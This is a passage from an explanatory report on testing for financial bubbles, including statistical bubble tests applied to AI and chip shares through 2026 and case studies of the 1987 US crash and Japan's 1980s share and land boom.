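|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
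| Price-to-dividend ratio | 20 | 22.2 | 25 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 40 | 50 |

The ratio rises by 11% in the first year and 25% in the last, although every price in the table equals fundamental value. Steadily improving expectations are therefore enough to make the ratio explosive. Later data might show that investors expected too much, but the test cannot detect this at the time.

Wang and Chen accept that such tests can identify explosive prices but cannot prove irrationality. They also suggest tracking the log of the price minus the log of a model's estimate of value. If this gap persists and widens, it is stronger evidence of a bubble when the price is also explosive, sentiment is extreme and revenue is weak, though the joint-hypothesis problem remains.

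### Changing volatility and the AI shares of 2026

The usual critical values come from simulated prices with constant volatility, but actual share prices have calm and turbulent periods that can last for months. When a share's typical daily move rises from 1% to 4%, a random walk can move as far in one month as it normally would in sixteen. A chance run of large gains then looks like acceleration, and the test wrongly signals a bubble. For example, the 2011 method signals a bubble in Nvidia's shares from June to November 2023, a period of high volatility, but Sarkar and Wells regard this signal as spurious.

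Their remedy has three parts. They set the threshold for the start of a bubble using simulated random walks whose volatility changes and stays high or low for long periods. They set a separate threshold for the end, because a price that has just been explosive no longer behaves like the random walks used to set the first. To exclude brief signals, they require the statistic to stay above the first threshold for two months to mark a start, and below the second for one month to mark an end. A user watching in real time would therefore learn of a bubble about two months after the start date the test assigns to it.

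Sarkar and Wells applied this method to 12 large technology and chip companies, and dated the clearest episodes as follows.

| Share | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 | March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 | September 2024 |
| TSMC | September 2025 | Still running when the data ended in 2026 |
| Alphabet | October 2025 | Still running |
| Micron | October 2025 | Still running |

The paper reports shorter episodes of exuberance in Palantir, Broadcom, ASML and Meta, and no sustained one in Apple, Microsoft or Amazon. The Nasdaq index showed no significant exuberance between 2020 and 2026. Another part of the paper dates Nvidia's episode from January to August 2024, so even the preferred method does not produce a single set of dates.

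The new method flags far fewer shares as exuberant than the 2011 method does. For 2022 to 2026, the 2011 method flags 11 of the 12 shares and the new one flags six. For 2018 to 2020, when Palantir was unlisted for most of the period, the 2011 method flags ten of the other 11 shares and the new one flags one. Sarkar and Wells consider it implausible that nearly every share was in a bubble in both periods.

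Much of this selectivity may come from a stricter threshold rather than better handling of volatility. The version they recommend uses the statistic n(δ̂ − 1), where n is the number of observations and δ̂ is the estimate of δ, with no correction for volatility. With 1,000 observations, their threshold for the start of a bubble, ln(n)/10, is about 0.69. The threshold they attribute to the 2011 method, ln(ln n)/100, is about 0.02.

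Their simulations raise a similar doubt. When they planted a bubble in artificial data with constant volatility, the new method found its start in 81 to 83% of trials and the old one in 73 to 76%. When volatility varied most, the rates were 66% and 62%. The new method's advantage was therefore largest when volatility was constant, as the old method assumes. These rates also don't measure how often either method gives a false alarm.

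The choice of companies also matters. Sarkar and Wells took the largest technology and chip companies by market value in March 2026, and a share usually gets onto such a list by rising a great deal. Ross's simulation showed that choosing a window around a peak creates patterns, and choosing shares after they have risen can have a similar effect. The threshold for a start is also fairly lenient, since about one random walk in ten would exceed it at a given sample size. Luck would therefore produce one or two signals among 12 shares. Six is clearly more than that, but these shares tend to move together, so they are not 12 separate tests.

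The evidence is strongest for Micron. Sarkar and Wells estimated δ for each share over 2022 to 2026. Every estimate except Tesla's was above 1, but only Micron's 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 1. For the other shares, including Alphabet and TSMC, the data for the whole period were compatible with an ordinary random walk.

Sarkar and Wells call the end date a "collapse", which can mislead. They date Nvidia's collapse to August or September 2024 but also report that its share price rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024. The acceleration had stopped, but the price had not crashed. An investor who treats the end date as a sell signal would be relying on something the method does not measure.

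### The log-periodic power law model

Didier Sornette, a physicist at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, and co-authors developed a model that also tries to estimate when a bubble will end. They suppose that traders imitate one another, so that rising prices attract buyers and the growth rate itself rises. Growth of this kind cannot continue indefinitely. The log-periodic power law model describes the price by

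ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m cos[ω ln(t_c − t) − φ]

where

- p(t) is the price at time t, and t_c is the critical time at which the bubble is most likely to end,
- A is the logarithm of the price that the curve reaches at t_c,
- B is negative in a bubble, and m, between 0 and 1, controls how sharply growth accelerates,
- C is the size of the swings around the trend, ω controls how quickly they speed up, and φ shifts their timing.

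If m is 0.5, the growth rate of the trend doubles each time the time left before t_c falls to a quarter, for example from 16 months to four. If ω is about 9, each swing lasts half as long as the one before. An analyst estimates t_c by fitting the curve to past prices. In the model, a bubble can end without a crash, so the change in the price's behaviour at t_c could be a plateau.

The curve has seven adjustable numbers, which makes it easy to fit to a rising price, and many values of t_c can fit almost equally well. Sornette and colleagues therefore repeat the fit on many windows that end on the same day and count how many give acceptable values. The confidence indicator is the share of windows that pass, so it is 0.3 if 60 of 200 do. The conditions for an acceptable fit come from their experience with earlier bubbles, so success on those bubbles is weak evidence that the method works.

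#### Forecasts made before the outcome

Forecasts published in advance are a better test, and they have had mixed results. On 10 July 2009, Sornette and colleagues forecast that the boom in Shanghai's share index would most likely end between 17 and 27 July. The index peaked on 4 August and lost more than 20% within four weeks, so the forecast was about a week early. In *The US 2000–2002 Market Descent* (2002), Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou used a version of the model for falling markets to forecast a severe decline in US shares that would begin by early 2003 and last into the first half of 2004. The S&P 500 instead rose by 26% in 2003.

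Individual forecasts like these can give a biased picture, because successes attract more attention than failures. Sornette's group started the Financial Bubble Experiment in November 2009 to prevent this. The researchers wrote down their forecasts and published only a digital fingerprint of each document, a code that would change if anyone altered the text. They planned to release the documents six months later. The group could not quietly drop its failures, and the forecasts could not influence the markets in the meantime.

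The first round had only four assets by December 2009. If each had a 50% chance of turning in some way during the period, all four forecasts would be correct by luck once in 16 attempts. Distinguishing skill from luck would require a larger set of assets and a definition of success that excludes a pause in the rise.

Dongshuai Zhao and Sornette tested the confidence indicator on a much larger scale in *Bubbles for Fama from Sornette* (2021), which Alpha Architect summarises. They used daily prices for 28 Chinese industries from 2004 to 2020 and 24 US industry groups from 2009 to 2020. High readings during a rise tended to precede steep declines, and lower readings tended to precede plateaus. Zhao and Sornette concluded that bubbles can be detected systematically in advance and that their results strongly reject the efficient-market hypothesis.

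The number of alarms makes that conclusion harder to accept. Zhao and Sornette counted 1,131 alarms during price rises in China and 546 in the United States, or about two and a half a year for each Chinese industry and two a year for each US industry group. Greenwood and colleagues' screen flagged 40 booms in 48 industries over 88 years, roughly one for every hundred years of an industry's history. Several alarms can belong to the same boom, but US industry groups did not crash twice a year between 2009 and 2020. An average decline after strong alarms could still be real, but an investor could not work out from it how often an alarm precedes a fall of, say, 40%, which is the number needed to compare the model with a base rate.

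In *Testing for Financial Crashes Using the Log Periodic Power Law Model* (2013), David Brée and Nathan Joseph fitted the model's curve to the prices before each of 11 crashes in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. Only seven of the 11 crashes had fitted values within the ranges that Sornette and a co-author had earlier given as typical of bubbles. Brée and Joseph found that the model could have predicted the index's large fall in 2008, but they concluded that the data only partly support the model. Because they started from crashes, their results show how often the model missed one but not how often it would give a false alarm.

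### What analysts and short sellers believed

Christian Stolborg of Copenhagen Business School and Robin Greenwood of Harvard studied beliefs instead of price patterns. Their paper, *Bubble Beliefs* (2025), is also a chapter of Stolborg's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Empirical Asset Pricing* (2026). They examined 5,306 episodes in which an individual US share boomed and then crashed, over 43 years. Powell (2026), in *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger*, lists the conditions that a share had to meet:

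- its price had at least doubled over the previous year,
- it traded at more than five times either its sales or its book value per share,
- its return in the current month was positive, and
- it then fell by at least 50% within 24 months.

Klement, in *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*, adds that the price had to double within the last six months. The definition combines a boom and subsequent crash with a valuation condition, so it does not show that any share was priced above its fundamental value.

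Analysts were very optimistic about these shares. At the peak, they forecast an average return of 52% over the next year, and only 7% of forecasts were negative. They expected earnings to grow by more than 30% a year over the long term, compared with less than 15% for the average share. Analysts disagreed about the shares, but Stolborg and Greenwood describe this as variation "in the degree of optimism". The whole range of forecasts shifted upward during the rise, according to The Evidence-Based Investor.

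Analysts are habitually too optimistic. According to Powell, they forecast a return of 35% for the average share, which is several times what shares have usually earned. The 52% they forecast for the shares that crashed was therefore only 17 percentage points above the average. Their forecasts are also an imperfect guide to what investors believed, because many analysts work for banks that want business from the companies they cover.

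Short selling was also low. Three months before the peak, short sellers had borrowed and sold about 5% of the average company's shares, less than for the market as a whole. The figure rose only after the crash had begun. Borrowing fees were high throughout the rise and highest near the peak, so the low figure may not mean that few investors thought the shares overpriced. Powell concludes that sceptics existed but could not find enough shares to borrow. The abstract that The Capital Spectator reprints is worded more cautiously. It describes a "limited presence of skeptics", with warnings from the share-lending market in a few cases.

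These findings cover only shares that crashed, and analysts might have been just as optimistic about booming shares that did not. Stolborg and Greenwood therefore tested which beliefs predicted a crash after a price run-up. When forecasts of long-term earnings growth were one standard deviation higher, the chance of a crash was 75% rather than 67%. High fees for borrowing shares also predicted crashes, but the amount of short selling did not.

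The starting figure of 67% is a useful base rate. About two in three expensive shares that had at least doubled went on to halve within two years. This is higher than the 53% rate for industries, even though shares had to fall further to count, as one would expect because individual shares are more volatile. Analysts' optimism raised the rate by eight percentage points, a modest addition to what price and valuation already showed.

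Timing was difficult even for these shares. About 75% of them fell by half within a year of their peak, and the rest took longer. A short seller who shorted one of the slower ones exactly at its peak would have paid high borrowing fees for more than a year before the price halved.

### Whether talk of a bubble is a warning

Fewer than 10% of press articles about these shares used words such as "bubble" or "overvalued", and the proportion did not increase when the crash began. GameStop, a video-game retailer whose shares soared in January 2021, was an exception because journalists called it a bubble while the price was still rising. The internet company Yahoo was more typical, as journalists seldom called it a bubble during its rise in 1999.

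Even the Yahoo case can be read in two ways. Powell finds little sign that the press recognised a bubble before the peak. Klement reads the same study as showing that talk of a bubble in Yahoo increased about a year before the peak. By the time the price collapsed, the share of articles mentioning a bubble had fallen to about half its 1997 and 1998 level, and it didn't rise again until 2003.

Both writers conclude that widespread bubble talk makes an imminent crash less likely. Powell notes that Google searches for "AI bubble" peaked in early November 2025 and had mostly faded by mid-January 2026, and argues that November was probably the safer moment. Chip shares kept rising until June, then fell by about a quarter. This fits Powell's argument, but it is a single case, and the fall was well short of a 40% crash.

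The figures on press coverage cannot support the general claim, because they come from shares that crashed. They show that bubble talk missed most crashes. Whether talk is reassuring depends on how common it was in booms that did not crash. Suppose that two in three booms crash, as in Stolborg and Greenwood's data, and that heavy bubble talk accompanies 10% of those. The chance of a crash after heavy talk then varies widely:

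| Booms without a crash that had heavy bubble talk | Chance of a crash when there is heavy talk |
|---|---|
| 2% | 91% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 30% | 40% |

The word "bubble" is absent before 90% of crashes in all three rows. Its use is still a strong warning in the first row, but it carries no information in the second and is reassuring in the third.

In *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles*, Lamont argues that widespread talk of a bubble is a sign of one. Lamont was responding to the fund manager Cathie Wood, who was reassured that so many people were worried about AI shares. In April 1929, *The New York Times* reported warnings of a "speculative mania", and in March 2000 it reported that the economist Franco Modigliani was calling the market a bubble. Journalists used the word "bubble" almost 6,000 times in 1999, according to a count by James Mackintosh of *The Wall Street Journal*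 that Lamont cites. Use of the word peaked in 2002, after prices had fallen a long way.

Lamont and the Stolborg and Greenwood study can both be right because they concern different things. As Lamont points out, a boom in the whole market is national news, whereas most of the 5,306 episodes involved companies that few journalists covered. The study's results on press coverage therefore should not be applied to the whole market or to AI shares as a group.

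Lamont's examples, however, are famous bubbles, chosen because they were bubbles, and Lamont acknowledges not having done a rigorous analysis over time. The same newspapers may have printed similar warnings in years when nothing followed. The study of 170 years of *The Economist* is better evidence on this point because it also covers the quiet years. It found that only unusually intense warnings were informative.

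## First past case: the US stock market before October 1987

On 25 August 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, closed at a record 2,722. It had risen by 250% from 777 in August 1982, and by 44% from 1,896 at the end of 1986. On 19 October it fell by 22.6%, which remains the largest one-day decline in stock market history, according to Bernhardt and Eckblad's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*.

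The fullest account of the boom and the crash is by the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady Commission after its chairman, Nicholas Brady. The commission judged from pre-crash data that prices were excessive by August, but this view should be treated with some caution because its members and staff already knew that the crash had followed.

### What an investor could see in August

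At the start of 1987 the S&P 500 sold for 16 times the previous year's earnings. By the August peak the index had risen 39%, to about 22 times the same earnings. For an investor who expected profits to grow by 20% in 1987, it was selling for between 18 and 19 times that year's earnings. CAPE was about 18, compared with a long-run average of around 15 and more than 30 before the 1929 crash, so it gave little warning.

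Shares looked worse next to bonds. The constant-growth formula V = D₁/(r − g) rearranges to g = r − D₁/V, where D₁/V is roughly the dividend yield. With r set to the yield on long-term government bonds, g is the rate at which dividends must grow for ever for shares to match bonds. Early in 1987 bonds yielded 7.5% and shares 3.6%, so the required growth was 3.9% a year. In August bonds yielded at least 8.4% and shares about 2.7%, which raised it to about 5.7%. An investor who wanted three extra percentage points of return for the risk of holding shares needed dividends to grow by about 8.7% a year for ever, faster than the US economy could plausibly grow.

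According to the Brady Commission's staff report, by the end of May 1987 various Wall Street analysts put the S&P 500 at 25 to 40% above the level that interest rates justified. But the dividend yield left out a large part of what shareholders were receiving. Since 1984, US companies had retired far more shares than they issued, through takeovers and repurchases, and the cash went to investors. Anyone who counted that cash as income could defend a higher price.

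Other signs favoured the optimists. According to the Commission's staff, rising markets had usually ended amid tighter money, a sharp rise in short-term interest rates, a looming recession and heavy issuance of new shares. None of these was present in early summer. Yields on Treasury bills had risen by about 10% from their low, compared with a typical 25 to 30% before earlier peaks. Forecasters expected the economy to grow by 2.5 to 3%, and most large brokers predicted double-digit growth in profits.

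Share prices were vulnerable to a fall in the dollar. The United States imported far more than it exported, and its government relied on foreign investors, especially Japanese ones, to buy its bonds. If the dollar fell, those investors would want higher yields, and higher bond yields make shares worth less. The largest economies had agreed in February to stabilise the dollar, but it fell from 154 yen to 139 by the end of April and weakened again in August. In early September the Federal Reserve raised its discount rate, the rate at which it lends to banks, from 5.5% to 6%.

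These figures showed that shares were expensive relative to bonds, but not when they would fall. Similar figures had already proved misleading that year. Bond yields jumped from 7.5% to 9% in the spring, and the S&P 500 lost 8% in little more than a week in April, but it was back near its high in May and then rose further. The market had dropped by 8 to 12% eleven times in 18 months, and investors who sold because of high valuations had regretted almost every sale.

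The Dow had also more than doubled in three years, so Goetzmann's base rate for national markets applies. A careful forecaster in late August could therefore have said that US shares looked overpriced by a quarter or more, unless bond yields fell or companies kept buying back shares, and that they had about a 5% chance of halving within a year. The explosive-root test flags 1986–87, but economists developed it decades later.

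### The fall, day by day

On the morning of Wednesday 14 October the government announced a trade deficit of $15.7 billion for August, about $1.5 billion more than expected. Traders sold dollars and bonds, and the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds passed 10% for the first time in two years. The same morning, news spread that members of a House of Representatives committee were filing a bill to end tax benefits for financing takeovers. Shares in likely takeover targets, which had led the market up, collapsed.

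| Day | Change in the Dow | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 October | −95 points | Trade figures and the takeover bill |
| Thursday 15 October | −57 | A drop of 53 points in the last half hour |
| Friday 16 October | −108 | The largest one-day fall in points until then |
| Monday 19 October | −508 (22.6%) | The Dow closed at 1,738 on record volume |
| Tuesday 20 October | +102 | Violent swings, then company buybacks |

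On Monday, many shares in New York did not open for the first hour because sell orders swamped the dealers responsible for them. After 1 p.m., news broke that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, had mentioned a possible temporary trading halt. Carlson (2006), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, notes that this reportedly prompted more selling by traders who feared a halt would leave them unable to sell. Before Tuesday's opening, the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash. Prices jumped, fell back to Monday's close by noon, and recovered in the afternoon as large companies announced they would buy their own shares.

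### How portfolio insurance turned falls into sales

Portfolio insurance was a trading rule that pension funds and other institutions used to limit their losses. No insurer paid out if prices fell. The fund tried to protect itself by selling shares on the way down, as follows:

1. The fund chooses a floor, a value below which it does not want to fall.
2. A computer model works out how much to hold in shares and how much in cash, given the distance to the floor.
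3. When share prices fall, the fund moves closer to its floor, and the model tells it to sell.
4. When prices rise, the model tells it to buy.

A fund worth $100 million with a floor of $80 million might have a rule to hold three times the gap between the two in shares, which is $60 million, and the other $40 million in cash. If the market falls by 10%, the shares are worth $54 million and the fund $94 million. The gap is now $14 million, so the fund can hold only $42 million in shares and must sell $12 million, a fifth of its original holding. The Commission found that typical models required sales of at least this proportion after a 10% fall.

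A single fund can do this without affecting the price. By October 1987, though, such rules covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. At the lower figure, each percentage point off the market required about $1.2 billion of sales. Suppose (the number is invented) that other investors would absorb only $2.4 billion of sales for each further point off the price:

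| Step | Fall, in points of the starting price | Sales it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 10 | $12 billion |
| First round of sales | 5 | $6 billion |
| Second round | 2.5 | $3 billion |
| Third round | 1.25 | $1.5 billion |
| All rounds together | 20 | $24 billion |

The selling doubles the fall. If each point of decline triggers enough sales to cause a further k points, an initial fall of F becomes F/(1 − k). Here k is 0.5. With a quarter as much money in portfolio insurance, k would be 0.125 and an initial 10% fall would grow to about 11.4%. If the same sales pushed prices down twice as far, k would be 1, and the rounds of selling would continue until something else stopped them.

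Most insurers sold index futures (contracts whose value follows a share index) in Chicago instead of selling shares directly, because futures were cheaper to trade. When that selling pushed futures below the price of the shares, arbitrageurs (traders who profit from such gaps) bought the futures and sold the shares in New York, which spread the selling to the stock market.

The rule also assumed that a fund could always sell near the last price. *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* (Rubinstein, 1988) lists low trading costs and prices that move without jumps as the rule's two preconditions. Neither held on 19 October. Most programmes still stayed at or above their floors, but many did worse than their users expected.

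### The Brady Commission and its critics

In the Brady Commission's account, the trade figures and the tax bill started the decline, and sellers who ignored price then turned it into a crash. Under their models, portfolio insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by Friday evening, but they had sold less than $4 billion. A few mutual funds also had to sell to repay departing customers. Other traders could foresee these sales and sold first. On Monday, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares in New York, out of $21 billion traded. Portfolio insurers also sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares in Chicago, more than 40% of the volume there excluding market makers' own trades. One institution sold thirteen batches of shares, each worth almost $100 million.

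The economist Fischer Black agreed with part of this explanation, in that he thought all the very large sellers on 19 October were following some rule of selling after prices fell. He doubted the rest because no sensational headline set off the break, and the steep drop in takeover shares that day may have been a result of the crash. Any large decline makes a pending takeover more likely to fail.

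Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, objects that selling after a fall is much older than portfolio insurance. Investors had long used stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if the price drops to a set level. Some of the funds that bought portfolio insurance would have sold anyway, so their share of the volume overstates the effect of the insurance. Shiller also saw portfolio insurance as a fad. The mathematics behind it had been available since the early 1970s, yet a database of business periodicals contained six references to the strategy in 1985 and 41 in 1986.

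Markets with little or no portfolio insurance fell too. London was down 10% by midday on Monday, before the worst of the selling in New York, and Tokyo fell by almost 15% on Tuesday. Shiller, Kon-Ya and Tsutsui surveyed Japanese institutions for *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash* and found that they had reacted mainly to the drop in US prices, and that their attitudes and behaviour closely resembled those of American institutions. Falling prices can evidently spread without computerised selling rules. But the survey doesn't explain why US prices had dropped so far, so portfolio insurance may still have been a cause.

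Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, whose firm was the leading seller of portfolio insurance, had an obvious interest in how the crash was explained. In *Comments on the Market Crash*, they call both a general panic and the Commission's theory of a few large sellers plausible, but find evidence that is hard to reconcile with either. Scott Sumner, the sceptic about bubbles, goes further in a blog post, *The 1987 stock market crash; myths and reality* (2013), arguing that every theory of the crash implies other crashes like it, and that none has happened in the United States before or since. This is a good objection to explanations based on high valuations or bad trade figures, since both are common. It is weaker against explanations based on portfolio insurance, because its use grew more than fourfold in 1987 and many institutions abandoned it afterwards.

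### What investors told Shiller

Shiller sent questionnaires to investors immediately after the crash, and 605 wealthy individuals and 284 institutions replied. One question listed the ten main news stories of 19 October and the preceding week, and asked people to rate from one to seven how important each had been to them personally on the day of the crash. They could add another in a blank space, and 90 individuals and 55 institutions wrote something there. The most common addition was that the country had too much debt, which 33% of those individuals and 20% of those institutions wrote. No individual and only three institutions mentioned the takeover bill.

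Shiller takes this as evidence against the trigger the Commission identified, but the evidence is weakened by the fact that most people left the space blank. The bill could also have led investors to sell even if they had never heard of it. In the Commission's account, it alarmed investors in general but specialists in takeover shares most of all, and the specialists' selling then spread to the rest of the market. Other investors could then have sold because prices were falling.

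The survey gives more direct evidence on portfolio insurance. Only 5.5% of institutions said they used it, while 10.2% of institutions and 10.1% of individuals had some kind of stop-loss policy. These percentages are shares of investors, not of money, so they don't measure how much each group sold.

About a third of the individuals and half of the institutions also said they had thought or talked about 1929 in the few days before the crash. Shiller concluded that investors had been primed to wonder whether any sharp fall was a crash, and that many decided this one was and sold. But the respondents were recalling their thoughts after the largest fall in history, and Shiller had no earlier survey of how often investors thought about 1929 in an ordinary month. He conceded that nobody had measured such psychological factors well enough to establish their importance.

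### Whether a bubble burst

The Dow ended 1987 at about 1,939, up 2% for the year. It regained its August 1987 peak in August 1989, and the US economy kept growing throughout.

The rise in stock prices before October 1987 was not a bubble under the definitions that use only prices. The Dow fell by 36% from its August peak to its October low, and the S&P 500 fell by about a third. Neither index fell by half, or even by the 40% that Greenwood and colleagues require for a crash. A forecaster who predicted in August 1987 that the market would fall by 40% would have raised a false alarm, even though the market went on to have the worst day in its history.

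Fama's definition of a bubble requires a predictable decline. Rising bond yields and high valuations preceded the crash, but both were also present in May, and the S&P 500 then rose about 16% before it peaked. A signal that failed once and succeeded once in five months is poor evidence that the decline was predictable.

The comparison with fundamental value is a closer call. A discounted-earnings model at the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, put prices about 30% too high in mid-1987, and the crash brought them down to the model's level. But the model also showed prices 25% too high in 1991–92, when the error was in the analysts' forecasts rather than in prices. The Commission's staff calculated that, with bond yields above 10%, the Dow should have been at about 2,200 in mid-October. It was just over 2,500, or 14% too high by that estimate, and the crash took it to 21%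 below the estimate. Later prices also favour the sceptics. The Dow nearly tripled in the ten years after its August peak, so even someone who bought at the peak did well by waiting.

Tuesday's price swings are the best evidence that some of the fall came from how people traded. At 12:15 p.m. the Chicago exchange suspended trading in S&P 500 futures, which cut off most of the insurers' selling. The Dow rose by 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The prospects of American companies cannot have changed that much in so little time, although rumours and buyback announcements may also have moved prices.

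After the forced selling stopped, the Dow settled between 1,900 and 2,000, which left about three-quarters of the loss since 13 October in place. Prices should have returned to their old level if forced selling had caused the whole decline. Some of it was therefore probably a lasting correction of prices that had been too high for the level of interest rates. Investors may also have demanded a higher return after learning that the market could lose a fifth of its value in a day, which would lower prices even if the old ones had been reasonable. The evidence is consistent with shares being moderately overpriced and the trading system making their fall much faster and deeper. It does not establish that prices had risen far beyond what future income could justify.

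### Predicting the crash without diagnosing a bubble

Carlson notes that on 12 October, a week before the crash, *The Wall Street Journal* reported fears that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks" in a falling market. Anyone who knew roughly how much money followed portfolio insurance rules could forecast that a moderate fall, whatever its cause, would become a large one. They did not need to know whether shares were overpriced.

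The reverse error is to predict the fall but misread what it means. Several people owe their fame to warnings before October 1987, among them Elaine Garzarelli, Robert Prechter and Paul Tudor Jones, who had compared the market with that of 1929. Shiller recalls that the gloomiest version of this comparison, Ravi Batra's *The Great Depression of 1990*, was a best-seller in 1987. Readers who sold their shares in August because of the book avoided the crash, but the depression it predicted did not come. The recession that began in July 1990 was mild and lasted eight months.

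## Second past case: Japanese shares and land, 1985 to 1990

The Nikkei 225, an index of large companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, stood at 13,113 at the end of 1985. On 29 December 1989 it closed at 38,915, almost three times as high. *The Japanese Bubble* (Barsky 2009) reports that land prices in Japan's six largest cities also nearly tripled after inflation between 1985 and 1990. The Nikkei took 34 years to regain its 1989 peak, compared with the two years US shares took to regain their 1987 peak.

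### Cheap money and loans against land

In September 1985 five governments agreed, in the Plaza Accord, to push the dollar down. A dollar bought about 240 yen before the agreement, 152 a year later and 121 at the end of 1987. Japanese exporters struggled, and the government was trying to reduce its borrowing, so the Bank of Japan had to support the economy. *Monetary and Financial Policy*, a history by Japan's Ministry of Finance, lists five cuts in the Bank's discount rate. The cuts lowered the rate from 5% in January 1986 to 2.5% in February 1987, a record low at the time, and it stayed there until 31 May 1989.

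Large companies were meanwhile raising more of their money by selling shares and bonds, so banks looked for other borrowers and lent heavily to property businesses and small firms, with land as security. Shiratsuka points out in *The asset price bubble in Japan in the 1980s* that if a borrower's profits depend on land prices, a fall in those prices takes away both the profits and the security, so the bank has in effect lent without security.

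Low interest rates cannot have started the rise in land prices. Commercial land in the three central wards of Tokyo rose by 54% in 1985, before the first interest rate cut. Posen (2011) notes that property prices rose by 50% in the two years before the easing and kept rising after the Bank of Japan began to tighten. Ito and Iwaisako, in *Explaining Asset Bubbles in Japan*, trace the first increases in asset prices to a jump in bank lending to real estate. As early as July 1985, the Ministry of Finance asked banks not to finance speculative land deals, the first of several such requests.

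### What a price-earnings ratio of 50 or 60 meant

At the end of 1987, four widely used measures put Japanese shares at 50, 53, 58 and 82 times yearly earnings. The US ratio was about 14. Defenders of Japanese prices said the two countries' ratios were not comparable, because Japanese companies owned one another's shares and reported their profits conservatively.

French and Poterba tested this defence in *Were Japanese stock prices too high?* (1991). They had submitted a first version by March 1990, so most of their evidence was available to an investor at the peak. They used an index of 350 non-financial companies and made three adjustments to bring its ratio into line with US accounting.

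The largest adjustment was for cross-shareholdings. Toyota, for example, owned more than 40% of four other listed companies. Toyota's share price reflected its claim on all of their profits, but the earnings in the usual ratio included only the dividends they paid to Toyota. French and Poterba removed the shareholdings from the price and the dividends from the earnings, which multiplies the ratio by

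(1 − h)/(1 − hd)

where h is the value of the shares that the companies held, as a fraction of their own market value, and d is the fraction of profits paid out as dividends. In 1988 h was about 0.41 and d about 0.28, so the ratio fell by a third.

The second adjustment added back money that Japanese companies deducted from profits to cover future costs such as retirement payments. The third concerned depreciation, the yearly charge for the wear of buildings and machines. Japanese companies had to use the same depreciation method for their tax returns and their published accounts. Nearly all chose a fast method to save tax, which also lowered their reported profits while the companies were growing.

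| Ratio at the end of 1988 | |
|---|---|
| As reported | 54.3 |
| Without cross-shareholdings | 36.3 |
| With reserves added back | about 35 |
| With US-style depreciation | 32.1 |

The defenders were therefore about half right. They could also have corrected the claim, popular at the time, that Japan's stock market had become larger than America's. Headline figures showed it 36% larger at the end of 1989, but they counted many shares twice. Without the double counting, it was about two-thirds the size of America's.

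Accounting did not explain the rise in the ratio. Japanese rules moved closer to American ones during the 1980s, yet the adjusted ratio nearly doubled in a single year.

| | End of 1985 | End of 1986 | End of 1988 | End of 1989 | August 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported ratio | 29.4 | 58.6 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 36.6 |
| Adjusted ratio | 18.2 | 35.7 | 32.1 | 32.6 | 22.5 |

A temporary fall in profits partly explains the increase in the price-earnings ratio in 1986. Earnings per share fell by 28% that year as the yen rose, while share prices rose by a little over 40%. An investor who expected profits to recover could reasonably have paid an unusually high multiple of one bad year's earnings. Profits then grew by 26%, 30% and 18% over the next three years. If share prices had not changed, the reported ratio would have fallen to about 30 by the end of 1989, but prices rose almost as fast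 as profits and the ratio stayed above 50. Investors had already paid for the recovery in 1986, so it could not justify the prices of 1989, when they were paying for a further recovery in profits.

### Growth, interest rates and land

That leaves the other two terms in the valuation formula, expected growth and the return that investors require. French and Poterba calculated how much each would have had to change in 1986. If Japanese companies could keep finding exceptionally profitable investments forever, the gap between the required return and growth, r − g, needed to shrink only from 2.25 to 1.37 percentage points, a change too small for anyone to rule out.

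If the exceptional opportunities instead last only ten years, and investors require a 6% return, expected growth would have had to jump from about 4.5% to 14.5% a year. But published forecasts fell. In 1985, the Japan Center for Economic Research forecast that the economy would grow by 4.6% a year over five years. In its next forecast, in 1986, it lowered that to 3.0%.

French and Poterba estimate that long-term interest rates, after subtracting expected inflation, fell by about 1.25 percentage points in 1986, which would tend to raise share prices. If exceptional opportunities lasted 25 years, that fall would have raised the adjusted ratio from 18.2 to 27.7, compared with the actual 35.7. Real rates fell further in the United States, where the ratio rose by only 21%.

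Barsky, who uses "bubble" in the purely price-based sense, makes the best case for the optimists. The dividend yield in 1989 was about 0.5%, so the constant-growth formula implies that r − g was only half a percentage point. If r − g rose to one point, the price would halve. Modest changes in reasonable opinions could therefore produce both very high prices and a crash. Investors also had some reason to expect faster growth. The economy had grown by about 3.5% a year in the decade to early 1987 and then by about 5%. Japan had grown much faster than that before 1974, and might have been returning to some of that earlier growth.

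But under the same formula, the changes must last to have a large effect on prices. Barsky estimates that a one-point fall in interest rates adds only about 20% to share prices if the fall fades by 5% a year. Barsky also concedes that shares should have been even more expensive before 1974, when growth was fastest, and that households in the late 1980s did not spend as though they expected to be permanently richer.

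Some defenders of Japanese share prices based their case on land instead. Land made up 57% of Japanese companies' tangible assets in 1988, compared with about 12% in the United States, and its value had more than doubled in four years. In *The Cost of Capital in Japan*, Ando and Auerbach found that including even a conservative estimate of the unrecorded returns on this land raised Japanese companies' return on capital to the American level. On this view, buyers of Japanese shares were getting a normal return, partly through rising land values.

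The argument works only if the land was worth its price. French and Poterba cite estimates that residential land in Tokyo cost 150 times as much as in New York, while new office space rented for four times as much. Comparing these figures exaggerates the mismatch because they describe different kinds of property, but Japanese rents did not rise significantly while land prices soared. Low land taxes, crowding and restrictive planning rules could explain why Japanese land was expensive, but none of them had changed enough in the 1980s to explain why its price rose so much.

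### What investors in Tokyo and abroad believed

Foreign investors sold more Japanese stock than they bought every year from 1985 to 1989, and their share of the market fell from 8.8% in 1984 to 4.3% in 1989.

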